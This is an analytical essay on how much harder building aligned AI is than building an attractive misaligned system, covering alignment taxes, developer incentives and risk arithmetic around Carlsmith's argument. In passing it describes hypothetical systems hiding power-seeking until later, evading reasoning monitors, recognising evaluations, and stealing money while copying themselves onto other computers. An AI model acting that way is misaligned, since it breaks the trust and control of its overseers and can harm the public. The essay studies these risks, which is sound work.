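*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* responds to Hubinger's confidence about the easier end of Olah's scale. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot did not include brakes, which no pump had needed, and he allegedly crashed the vehicle into a wall. Similarly, developers might align one model, build a much more capable one, and discover a new problem only after the new model has escaped their control. The problem might have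 been easy to fix earlier.

Readers raised good objections to the essay. One argued that superintelligence will probably be a larger version of existing systems, so developers will practice on many smaller models first. The same reader pointed out that new catastrophic problems could appear at any step without being likely at every step. Another took Olah's scale to measure the total effort alignment requires, perhaps in hours of work. On this reading, having to succeed at the first attempt is part of what makes a problem hard, and the 80 percent method above would not count as easy, because raising its success rate to a safe level might take far more work than inventing it.

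Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, gives a reason to doubt that the first failure would be final. He considers an AI deciding whether to try to take over the world. Its decision depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much it would value success, how content it is with the alternative, how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, and how much it dislikes the prospect of failing. He argues that the classic arguments for AI risk assume a system so powerful that it can take over easily by many routes, so very little would deter it. A weaker misaligned system might decide not to try, or might try and fail, and people could learn from the failure.

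Carlsmith's 40 percent probability for his fifth premise is consistent with this, because it implies that humanity would more likely than not keep its power after the first trillion dollars of damage. This weakens the argument from the first attempt for systems of moderate ability, but less so for a system that could easily take over. Carlsmith thinks many sceptics would worry much more if they seriously imagined such a system.

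### How the two kinds of difficulty combine

The table gives an example and an expected outcome for each combination of absolute difficulty and gap.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Anthropic's optimistic scenarios, where training methods that companies already use are largely sufficient. Developers deploy aligned systems, and the main risks are misuse and disruption. | Fire-resistant tables that are simple to make but cost more than flammable ones. Some sellers take the cheaper option unless rules or buyers stop them. |
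| **Alignment is hard** | Self-driving cars, which are hard to make safe but also hard to sell if they are unsafe. The technology arrives late and does little harm. | Carlsmith's engineered chimpanzees, which can design vaccines but would seize power given the chance. Many people want to use them, and catastrophe is a serious risk. |

Alignment can be easy while the gap is large only if people judge the two by different standards, because the gap can't exceed the work that alignment takes. Six months of routine work is little for humanity to spend on preventing a catastrophe, but it could be a lot for a company whose rival is a few weeks behind. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes such a case, in which the leading developer knows how to align superintelligence but rushes ahead without doing the work because it fears a competitor. More alignment research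 would do little for this developer, but an agreement with the competitor might help a lot.

Self-driving cars illustrate what has to be true for hard alignment to be safe. Crashes are visible, so customers and regulators learn quickly which cars to avoid. Each crash also harms a limited number of people, so everyone else can act on the lesson. If an APS system behaves well until it has an opportunity to gain power, its failures might be neither visible nor limited in this way. Because of the small gap, developers would still gain little by knowingly choosing a misaligned system, but they could deploy one believing it was aligned.

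## Choosing a unit: money, performance, time and the alignment tax

Whether an aligned system is much harder to build than an attractive misaligned one depends on the unit used to measure difficulty. Suppose the aligned system costs 2 percent more, performs just as well and takes a year longer to build. The extra cost is small, but the delay might be decisive for a developer whose rival is six months behind. Carlsmith's premise doesn't specify a unit, so two people could agree on every fact of such a case and still disagree about whether the premise is true.

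### The alignment tax

Researchers usually discuss these costs as an alignment tax, or safety tax, which is the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with an unaligned one. The tax need not involve money. The LessWrong entry on the term also counts extra developer time and computing power, and lost performance.

The idea of an alignment tax came from Yudkowsky, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the term popular. In a 2019 talk, shared in *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano divides the work of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the effects of AI on the world. In a newsletter summary of the talk, Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax applies only to alignment. Money that a company spends on making its system more competent is therefore not part of the tax, which fits Carlsmith's narrow use of "misaligned".

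Yudkowsky had expressed the alignment tax as extra time. In an essay now on the Alignment Forum, he imagines two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One is responsible and hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claims the responsible project will normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

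His evidence is mostly from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. He guesses that surgeons need at least 50 percent longer to operate on people than they would for equally complex operations on large plants, if it were acceptable for 10 percent of the plants to die. He also lists work that only the careful AI project would do, such as building tools to monitor the system, waiting for humans to approve its major actions, and stopping to investigate surprises that a hastier team would patch over. These are impressions, not measurements. They make some delay likely but are weak evidence for a particular number.

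Yudkowsky's corner-cutting project also differs from the one in Carlsmith's premise because its product doesn't have to appeal to anyone. Carlsmith's misaligned system must please users and pass tests, and getting it to do so takes time. Yudkowsky's responsible project may also be aiming at something less capable than the corner-cutting one, since he calls its product "advanced AI" and the corner-cutting project's an "unlimited superintelligence". So his 50 percent figure doesn't estimate Carlsmith's gap.

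The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so there is no reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all the system's performance, and people must either deploy an unaligned system or do without AI. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between. Even with no tax, a developer might deploy a misaligned system by mistake.

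Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it. Paying it means companies and governments bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum entry on the tax includes here both persuading individual developers to pay and helping groups coordinate so that they can all pay. Reducing the tax means making existing algorithms easier to align, or speeding up work on algorithms that people can already align. Suppose developers can align method A but not method B, and B performs better. Research that makes A as good as B would remove the tax without any progress on aligning B.

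A developer chooses the aligned system if t ≤ w, where t is the alignment tax and w is the largest tax the developer will accept, in the same unit. Lowering t or raising w can change that decision. Carlsmith's difficulty premise is about t. One measure of w is how long a developer will wait for an aligned system before deploying without one.

### Performance, cost and date

A system can compete well in one unit and badly in another. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates three questions that people often merge. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, or better. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run than its rivals, and date-competitive if its developers can finish it sooner than its rivals or not much later.

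In his example, one AI project passes some threshold and then improves so fast that its owners gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. A competing project whose system is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

The same system could easily win in other circumstances. Kokotajlo also imagines an economy that speeds up over several decades and fills with AI agents, where the most popular designs shape the future. A delay of 100 days would hardly matter there, but price and quality would matter a great deal. In a third scenario, a few powerful factions scheme against each other for almost a decade. They need the most capable AI advisers they can get and don't much care about the cost.

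The choice of unit therefore depends partly on how one expects events to go. Kokotajlo rates alignment proposals on this basis, although he calls his ratings "mere hot takes". He expects that training leading systems to share human values would take a long time to get right, but that the result would be very capable and fairly cheap. There would be time for this in a slowly changing economy but not in the 100-day race. He also argues that in a long contest many designs appear, and small differences in cost and performance come to outweigh luck. A permanent tax of 1 percent might therefore do more damage in a slow contest than a long one-time delay.

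Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, makes a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payments to the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to make a newly trained model aligned enough to release.

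Leike also expresses lost performance as money, by asking how much extra computing power would restore it. Suppose a model becomes slightly worse at some task after alignment training, but does as well as before if it answers twice and keeps the better answer. Answering then takes twice the computing power, which is a tax of 100 percent. If the model needs the best of four answers on one task in ten, Leike puts the tax at 40 percent. This assumes that the four attempts come on top of an earlier one, and if the earlier answer counts as one of the four, the tax is 30 percent.

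This conversion removes the upper limit on the tax. A loss of performance can't exceed 100 percent, but if no amount of computing power restores the lost ability, the tax measured in computing power is infinite.

### How the tax differs from Carlsmith's premise

Measuring an alignment tax is not the same as measuring the gap in the third premise, even when both are in the same unit.

Developers measure the alignment tax for the level of safety they have chosen to aim for. Leike compares an unaligned model with a "more aligned" one, and a model can be more aligned without being aligned enough. A company might correctly report a tax of 5 percent for a model that passes all its tests, and the model might still seek power a month after release. Carlsmith's premise concerns systems that actually behave well on the inputs they receive. If building such a system would have required a tax of 40 percent,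 the company's 5 percent figure covers only passing its tests.

The size of the alignment tax also depends on the starting point. Leike measures from the pretrained model, which only predicts text. People comparing answers to typical prompts preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, to a GPT-3 base model with 175 billion parameters. By this measure, the tax was well below zero for most uses. But both systems in Carlsmith's comparison need training on human feedback, so the gap between them could still be large even if the tax relative to a text predictor is negative.

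A developer can also accept the alignment tax without learning whether doing so has made its model aligned. Yudkowsky's responsible project accepts a long delay and may still fail almost three times in four. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is a less hypothetical case. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review that quotes the model's system card at length, reports that OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards yet. The model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

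The reviewer takes the similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a model exactly as well aligned as its predecessor could get the same scores. Although OpenAI knows what it spent on the safeguards, it can't tell from these results how well aligned the model is.

Finally, an alignment tax measures what one developer gives up, while the premise concerns everyone who can build such systems. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. Restrictions on an image generator mainly prevent misuse, so they are not an alignment tax in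 Carlsmith's sense. But the same thing could happen with APS systems. If ten companies can build them and nine accept the tax, the tenth can still deploy a misaligned one, and its customers may include people the other nine turned away. This is why Christiano's first response needs coordination as well as persuasion.

### Ratios and differences

"Much harder" suggests a ratio, but whether a developer can keep its lead also depends on the absolute length of the delay. Suppose the aligned system takes 1.5 times as long to build as the misaligned one. If the misaligned system takes two months, the aligned one takes an extra month, and if the misaligned system takes four years, the aligned one takes an extra two years. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could stay ahead with a one-month delay but not with a two-year delay.

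The table shows the same problem in two ways, with the ratio fixed at 1.5 in the middle column and the delay fixed at six months in the last column.

| Time to build the misaligned system | Extra time if the aligned one takes 1.5 times as long | Ratio if the aligned one takes six months longer |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | One month | 4 |
| One year | Six months | 1.5 |
| Four years | Two years | 1.125 |
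| Ten years | Five years | 1.05 |

A ratio also depends on when we start measuring. Suppose a misaligned system takes four years to build, and the first three and a half years go to work that an aligned system would also need. The last stage takes six months for the misaligned system and a year for the aligned one. The aligned system then takes 1.125 times as long over the whole project, but twice as long over the last stage alone. The extra time is six months either way, so the difference is the safer number to use in a race between developers.

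Yudkowsky uses both measures when he sets the threshold at 50 percent or two years of extra time, "whichever is less". The 50 percent applies to projects of up to four years and the two years to longer ones, so a ten-year project meets his condition with a delay of only 20 percent. He chose a low bar because he was arguing with people who doubted that alignment would take significantly longer. But one extra month on a two-month project would meet it, so for short projects his claim could be true without much following from it. He also says that alignment could be "easy in theory and still take 50% more development time in practice", so the claim doesn't imply that the absolute difficulty is high.

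Money raises the same issue, because alignment's share of development costs can fall without alignment becoming any cheaper. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and he says most of this work would have taken about as much effort for a model ten times larger or smaller. For a model that cost ten times as much as GPT-3, the same amount would be between 0.5 and 2 percent. In practice, he thinks, companies spend more on aligning their more expensive models, and the methods that worked on earlier ones will at some point stop working.

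Leike also gives a case in which a huge ratio hardly matters. A tax of 10 percent on performance might be prohibitive for a company that sells access to a language model, because its customers can easily switch to a competitor. AI systems that do alignment research don't have to win customers. If their work would cost 1 percent of the next model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000 percent raises it only to 11 percent. This holds for one generation of models, but he notes that the taxes compound if each generation has a much higher tax than the last.

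### Converting delay into capability

To compare a delay with a loss of performance, we need an exchange rate between them. We can calculate one from data published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166, close to the 165 that the trend implied.

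At 14 points a year, the best competitors will improve by about 3.5 points while a developer delays its release for three months to work on alignment. The index rose by only 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and at that rate competitors would have gained 1.5 points over the same delay. The same alignment work now sets a developer back by more than twice as many points, even if it takes exactly as long as it used to.

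The calculation also works in reverse. A safety method that lowers a model's score by 2 points sets its developer back about as much as a seven-week delay, so a company can compare a method that weakens its model with one that only delays it.

The setback carries over to later models only if aligning one model delays work on the next. If the developer holds back a finished model but keeps training the next one, each release is 3.5 points behind where it could have been, and the losses don't accumulate. If it can't start the next model until it has aligned the current one, four such delays put it a year behind, or 14 points.

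The exchange rate is an average and is much less reliable for a single model. Epoch scores GPT-5.5 Pro at about 162, with a 90 percent interval of 159 to 165, which is wider than the effect of a three-month delay. For a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027, the trend gives 170, with an interval of 166 to 176, equivalent to almost nine months of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer statistical method meant to give the index better-justified uncertainty estimates.

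A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Overall, Astra was 2 points, or about seven weeks, ahead of Fable 5.1. In software engineering it was 3 points behind, or about eleven weeks if scores there rise at the overall rate. A company that sells coding tools would therefore consider itself behind even though it leads on the overall index.

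Index points also don't necessarily correspond to usefulness at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard it sets for an employee. A customer might not care that one model scores 3.5 points higher than another if neither can do the job unsupervised.

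Small delays can still affect a developer's place in the market. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other. A two-week delay would have set any of them back about half a point, but could have made the first to launch the last. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A leading model delayed by three months would probably have been overtaken before its release.

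The seven weeks measure how long a model leads, but a company can lead for longer by replacing its own model. On Epoch's list of record-setters, four OpenAI models in a row held the record, from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took it in June. Each of the four records was beaten within two months, but OpenAI stayed in the lead for about six.

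## Working out how much harder is enough for catastrophe

Converting a three-month delay into index points doesn't tell us whether three months is "much". Carlsmith does not define the word, but its meaning is limited by his third premise, which has to explain why somebody would deploy a dangerous system. The gap is large enough if it leads somebody to deploy one, so the size needed depends on the people who decide as well as on the engineering.

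### What the gap has to exceed

A developer's accepted delay is the largest alignment tax it will accept, measured in time. If building an equally capable aligned system would take longer than that, the developer deploys the misaligned one it already has.

Suppose three companies can build APS systems, and the gap is two months for each. One would wait a year, another six months, and the last three weeks. Their average wait is more than six months, far longer than the gap, but the last company still deploys. The least patient company sets the threshold, so the gap only has to exceed three weeks. A fourth company that would wait only a day doesn't lower the threshold if it can't build APS systems.

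The gap also differs between companies. A patient company that needs two years to align its system may deploy a misaligned one, even if a less patient company with better safety researchers doesn't.

One deployment is not yet a catastrophe. For a gap to lead to one, three things have to be true:

1. For at least one developer whose systems could do great harm, the gap exceeds the delay or cost that the developer will accept.
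2. The people who could stop the system either do not notice the fault in its objectives or put up with it.
3. This situation lasts until enough misaligned systems are in use to do the harm.

"Enough" could mean thousands of systems or just one. Carlsmith thinks that many systems, each doing limited damage and none coordinating with the others, could add up to a catastrophe. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries more about a single system that could design tiny machines to kill everyone at once, as he explains in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

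If a catastrophe requires many systems, how quickly people adopt them matters. Carlsmith replied to Soares that he expects long delays between the development of an advanced system and its large-scale use. He doubts that a military would put the first one it gets in charge of its nuclear weapons, and he points to the slow spread of electricity and self-driving cars. If customers take two years to trust a new system with important work, and an aligned replacement arrives after six months, few misaligned systems would be in powerful positions by then.

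But customers will only switch if they know of a reason to. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system with long-term objectives might behave well for a long time after deployment, because trying to gain power would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught. That could change later, for example if other misaligned systems had badly disrupted society. Misaligned systems may therefore stay in use even after an aligned one goes on sale, because their fault is still hidden.

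### Where a developer's patience comes from

Carlsmith divides a deployment decision into two parts: how likely the decision-makers think it is that the system is misaligned, and what they expect to gain or lose in each case. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these determine the delay they would accept.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its finished system is misaligned, and expects that deploying a misaligned system would lose it $20 billion, roughly the direct cost of the 737 MAX crashes to Boeing. Its expected loss from deploying now is $1 billion. If waiting would remove the risk but cost $250 million in sales each month, the company will wait up to four months.

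The system might also do $1 trillion of damage, most of it to other people. If the company had to bear all of that loss, its expected loss would be $50 billion and it would wait up to 200 months, more than sixteen years. A five-year gap would therefore be too long for the company to wait, although the public would be better off if it did.

Now suppose the system passes new tests, and the company lowers its estimate of the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The company's expected loss falls to $100 million, so it will wait only twelve days. If the system passed because it recognised the tests, it is just as likely to be misaligned as before, but a gap of twelve days, instead of four months, is now enough for the company to deploy it.

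Deploying a misaligned system can still bring benefits. Carlsmith notes that a company might profit for some time from a system that will seek power later, or use it to help solve social problems in the short term. He also lists prestige, the thrill of scientific progress and the wish to deploy before somebody else does. All of these give developers more to lose by waiting, without making the system any safer.

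### How the number of developers matters

The threshold depends on the least patient developer, so each new developer can lower it but can't raise it. Suppose each developer has a 90 percent chance of waiting for an aligned system, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of n developers doesn't wait is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 percent for one developer, 41 percent for five and 65 percent for ten. To keep the chance at 10 percent with ten developers, each would have to be about 99 percent likely to wait.

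The same calculation applies to repeated decisions. One developer that releases ten systems, with a 90 percent chance of waiting each time, also has a 65 percent chance of deploying at least one too early.

But the decisions probably aren't independent. Developers face the same laws, hire from the same pool of researchers and may use the same tests. Carlsmith mentions the ease of alignment as one reason the safety of different systems would be correlated. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that governments adopt strict rules, in which case every developer waits. Without the rules, each developer has a 50 percent chance of waiting. Each is still 90 percent likely to wait overall, but the chance that somebody deploys too early grows much more slowly as the number of developers increases.

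| Number of developers | Independent decisions | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Five | 41 percent | 19 percent |
| Ten | 65 percent | 20 percent |

With shared rules, the chance can't exceed 20 percent however many developers there are, because that is the chance that the rules don't exist. In this example, better rules would reduce the danger more than persuading individual companies. But if ten developers all rely on one flawed test, they may all deploy misaligned systems, and that single mistake could result in enough such systems for a catastrophe.

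Developers also react to each other. Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which one company takes more risk to keep its position, its competitors do the same, and the first company then takes even more. Once one developer has deployed, the others are less likely to wait. This doesn't change the chance that at least one developer deploys too early, but it increases the number that follow.

He also compares the problem to the "winner's curse", the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated what the item is worth. If ten developers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to deploy. The first companies to deploy are therefore likely to have underestimated the danger, even if the industry's average estimate is right.

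The least cautious developers aren't necessarily the most capable, and a reckless developer whose systems are too weak to do great harm doesn't affect how much harder alignment has to be for catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks companies that spend less on alignment might improve their systems faster, in which case the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems. But he also expects responsible developers to have some advantage in money and talent.

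### Thresholds that people have proposed

Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), published on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the only explicit figure. It says that a careful project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs 50 percent more development time or two more years, whichever is less.

Yudkowsky's threshold marks when the extra time counts as significant, and he did not derive it from what competitors would do. He asks doubters to imagine a software manager who has to add a critical feature that affects every part of a program. He finds it implausible that the manager could do this reliably in only 10 percent more time than a team that drops the feature and cuts corners.

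A catastrophe could happen even if building an aligned system takes only 10 percent longer than cutting corners. If the corner-cutting project takes ten years, the extra work takes one year, which is half of Yudkowsky's two-year threshold. A responsible developer with a six-month lead would still fall behind while doing that work. But if every developer were willing to wait three years, even a two-year gap would not lead anyone to deploy a misaligned system. Yudkowsky's threshold therefore can't replace comparing the gap with the delay developers will accept.

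Soares comes closer to this comparison with a threshold stated in words. He expects alignment to be hard enough that nobody can finish it between the time the first team has a sufficiently capable AGI and the time somebody else deploys one, though not harder than anything humanity has ever done. If somebody else deploys one three months later, an alignment problem that takes four months to solve is hard enough. He assigns this premise a probability of 95 percent.

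Carlsmith expects developers to have years of experience with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem. During those years they would make progress, with growing help from AI tools and weaker agents, instead of having to do all the work after building a dangerous system and putting it "on pause". Most of the work on an aligned system might then be done by the time the attractive misaligned one is ready, so the gap between them would be small even if alignment took a decade of work in total.

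Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about what decision-makers would tolerate. Soares imagines a developer that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer appear. He also imagines a state obtaining a copy of the system and deploying it riskily, so the developer decides that its own deployment is safer. Carlsmith finds the second story easy to imagine. He thinks the heads of leading laboratories would react much more strongly to explicit plans for killing everyone, but he is less sure about milder signs of bad intentions.

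### Small gaps that end badly and large gaps that end well

Suppose that an aligned system takes only two weeks longer to build, and every developer would wait three months for one. Their early models lied during testing, so the developers penalised the lies until they found no more in testing. Carlsmith warns that this kind of training may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people can detect. If that happens here, the developers will all believe their systems are already aligned, skip the extra two weeks, and deploy misaligned systems.

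Cutting the gap from two weeks to one day would not help these developers, because they don't know they need to do the extra work. A better test would help because, in the earlier calculation, it would raise their estimate of the risk and therefore the delay they would accept.

At the other extreme, suppose that an aligned system would take thirty years longer to build than a misaligned one. During an early trial, a misaligned system steals money and copies itself onto several hundred computers before engineers stop it. Governments ban such systems, and the ban holds until an aligned one is ready. Despite the thirty-year gap, there is no catastrophe, because nobody deploys a misaligned system in that time.

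Carlsmith points out that accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, probably by more than was good for them, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. He cites an estimate that Chernobyl cost about $770 billion, which is less than the trillion dollars in his fourth premise. Much smaller accidents with AI might therefore be enough to make developers wait.

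Soares disagrees. He argues that the coronavirus was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, yet it did not make governments stop dangerous research on viruses. If they can't stop research that benefits few people and that only a handful of academics defend, he writes, they are unlikely to restrain a profitable AI industry. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but he thinks that if an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people before it was stopped, the result would be research bans and strong international action. Soares agrees that this might be enough, but he thinks such an accident is unlikely because few systems would be capable enough to kill 50 million people and still too weak to kill everyone.

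The thirty-year example also shows that one response can affect two premises. A ban could make the third premise false by making misaligned systems too unattractive to deploy. It could also make the fourth premise false by preventing the few people who still find them attractive from doing much harm. A reader can count the ban against either premise, but should not lower both credences for the same reason.

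### The cost to careful developers who help with defence

In the cases considered so far, the gap causes harm by tempting or misleading a developer into deploying a misaligned system. Carlsmith describes another route, in which the gap can hinder people who try to correct the problem afterwards. They may use aligned AI to find misaligned systems, repair the damage and protect computers and factories. If alignment makes their AI slower, weaker or more expensive, they are at a disadvantage against systems whose developers did not accept those drawbacks.

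Suppose careful developers have 10 units of computing power and misaligned systems have 7. If an aligned system does as much work per unit as a misaligned one, the careful side has a clear advantage. But if the alignment tax is 50 percent, an aligned system needs 1.5 times as much computing power to do the same work. The careful side's 10 units then do only as much as 6.7 would without the tax, slightly less than the misaligned systems' 7.

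In general, let D be the defenders' resources, M the resources of the misaligned systems and t the tax. If equal resources give each side an equal chance, the defenders stay ahead only if D/(1 + t) > M, so t must be below D/M − 1. In the example, that limit is 43 percent. If defence takes 20 percent more work than attack, because defenders have to protect every computer while an attacker needs only one way in, the limit falls to 19 percent.

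Unlike the temptation to deploy, this threshold doesn't depend on the defenders' patience. They may be willing to accept the tax and still lose, so persuading them to accept a higher one doesn't help. It does help to lower the tax or reduce the resources available to misaligned systems.

The formula applies the tax to everything defenders use, which may be too pessimistic. Carlsmith expects AI without agentic planning, and specialised systems with short-term objectives, to help people detect and contain misaligned behaviour. Such systems might need little alignment work. Misaligned systems may also compete with each other, which would reduce the resources defenders must match. But copies of one misaligned system might cooperate more closely than any group of people can.

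Delay matters as well as computing power. When AI capabilities are rising quickly, a misaligned system gains more from its lead, and defenders have less time to learn from early failures and put protections in place.

### What the premise contributes to the total risk

Carlsmith's other five credences multiply to 0.128, so each additional ten percentage points of credence in the difficulty premise adds about 1.3 points to his estimate of the risk. The total risk is 2.6 percent for a reader who gives the premise 20 percent, 5.1 percent at Carlsmith's own 40 percent, and 10.3 percent at 80 percent. Someone certain that alignment is much harder gets 12.8 percent, because the other premises might still be false.

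The calculation treats "much harder" as either true or false and keeps the later credences fixed. But a reader who becomes more confident in the premise usually also comes to expect a larger gap in difficulty, which makes the later steps more likely. With a larger gap, alignment takes longer than more developers are willing to wait, so more misaligned systems are in use and trillion-dollar damage is more likely. Those systems also have more time to spread and face weaker defenders, so the damage is harder to stop before it becomes a permanent loss of power.

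Suppose the gaps that count as "much harder" are either moderate or enormous, and that Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are both true with probability 0.18 if the gap is moderate and 0.50 if it is enormous. A reader who gives a moderate gap 30 percent and an enormous one 10 percent then agrees with Carlsmith's numbers exactly, since the weighted average is 0.26, the product of his 65 and 40 percent for those premises. The table shows the results for readers with other views about the gap. Apart from Carlsmith's credences in his premises, the numbers are illustrative.

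| Credence in the difficulty premise | Moderate gap | Enormous gap | Total risk with later credences fixed | Total risk if they depend on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 18 percent | 2 percent | 2.6 percent | 2.1 percent |
| 40 percent | 30 percent | 10 percent | 5.1 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 60 percent | 10.3 percent | 16.6 percent |

The pessimistic reader's total is now eight times the optimist's instead of four times.

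Reviewers of Carlsmith's report also tended to raise or lower these numbers together. Ben Garfinkel gave the difficulty premise 15 percent and the next two 50 and 30 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the same three premises 75, 90 and 95 percent. If they had differed from Carlsmith only on the difficulty premise, their totals would have been 1.9 and 9.6 percent. Multiplying their own six credences gives 0.4 and 44 percent. These numbers don't show that beliefs about the gap caused the rest of the difference, because the two reviewers also disagree about how soon APS systems will be possible, and one may be more pessimistic in general.

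Carlsmith's credence in the premise is 40 percent if there are strong incentives to build APS systems, and 35 percent in his shorter version of the argument, which doesn't assume them. From this we can estimate his credence when incentives are weak. With an 80 percent chance of strong incentives, that case contributes 32 of the 35 points. The other 3 must come from the 20 percent chance of weak incentives, which implies a credence of 15 percent in that case. His figures are rounded, so the 15 percent is approximate, but it shows that he thinks weak demand makes the premise much less likely.

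The two versions are about equally sensitive to the difficulty premise. In the shorter one, Carlsmith gives a 65 percent chance that APS systems are possible and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if the difficulty premise is true, and these multiply to 0.13. Raising the difficulty credence by ten points therefore adds 1.3 points to the risk, as in the longer version.

### Counting competition twice

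Competition affects several premises at once. It increases demand for APS systems, makes developers more willing to deploy ones they have doubts about, and pressures others to follow. A reader who raises every credence because of competition might be counting it too often, but raising more than one can be reasonable.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an intense race between developers. The difficulty premise has a 60 percent chance of being true in a race and a 20 percent chance without one, so its overall chance is 40 percent. If the difficulty premise is true, the damage described in the fourth premise has an 80 percent chance of happening in a race and a 40 percent chance without one.

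The chance that both premises are true is half of 0.6 × 0.8 plus half of 0.2 × 0.4, which is 28 percent. Multiplying the separate credences gives the same answer if the credence in the fourth premise is conditional on the difficulty premise. If the difficulty premise is true, the chance of a race rises from 50 to 75 percent, so the credence in the fourth premise should be 70 percent. Multiplying that by the 40 percent credence in the difficulty premise gives 28 percent.

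A reader who forgets to update on this gives the fourth premise only 60 percent and gets 24 percent for both premises together. A reader who assumes a race throughout multiplies 0.6 by 0.8 and gets 48 percent, although the chance of a race is only 50 percent. Another reader might correctly reach 70 percent for the fourth premise and then raise it again because developers will be racing. That counts the race twice, because the 70 percent already accounts for the chance of a race.

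We can make the same mistake when we compare the gap with a developer's patience. Suppose alignment costs $1 billion in extra work and delays a release by four months, which loses $1 billion in sales to competitors. We can compare the $2 billion gap with the largest total cost the developer would accept. Or we can leave out the lost sales, use a gap of $1 billion, and lower the acceptable cost to allow for competitors. If we use the $2 billion gap and also lower the acceptable cost, we count the lost sales twice and may wrongly conclude that the developer will deploy a misaligned system.

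### The objection that many steps make the risk look small

Some critics think Carlsmith's estimate is too low because he multiplies so many credences, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". The trouble comes from choosing the numbers badly. The multiplication itself is correct, since the chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on.

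The best known example is Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and multiplied their probabilities. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who had watched Trump survive the first four should have given him a better than even chance at each of the last two. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a 2016 page by Jeff Kaufman, includes Yudkowsky's explanation that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. Yudkowsky adds that people often overlook other routes to the same result, although he doesn't think this was Silver's main mistake.

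Soares applies the objection to Carlsmith. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain about each step will tend to give it about 50 percent. Multiplied together, six such steps give about 1.5 percent, and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. He admits that his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe shows the same effect, falling from 77 percent with three steps to 69 percent when he quickly fills in all six.

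Kokotajlo also worries about this. He gives an overall risk of 65 percent, well above the 44 percent he would get by multiplying his six credences.

Carlsmith anticipated part of the objection. He wrote in the report that it may be hard to imagine fully accepting the earlier premises, and that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. He also acknowledged that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises are false. His three-step version was partly an attempt to check for these biases, and it also gives about 5 percent. This is only weak reassurance, because he was already used to the six-step version and tried to keep the two consistent.

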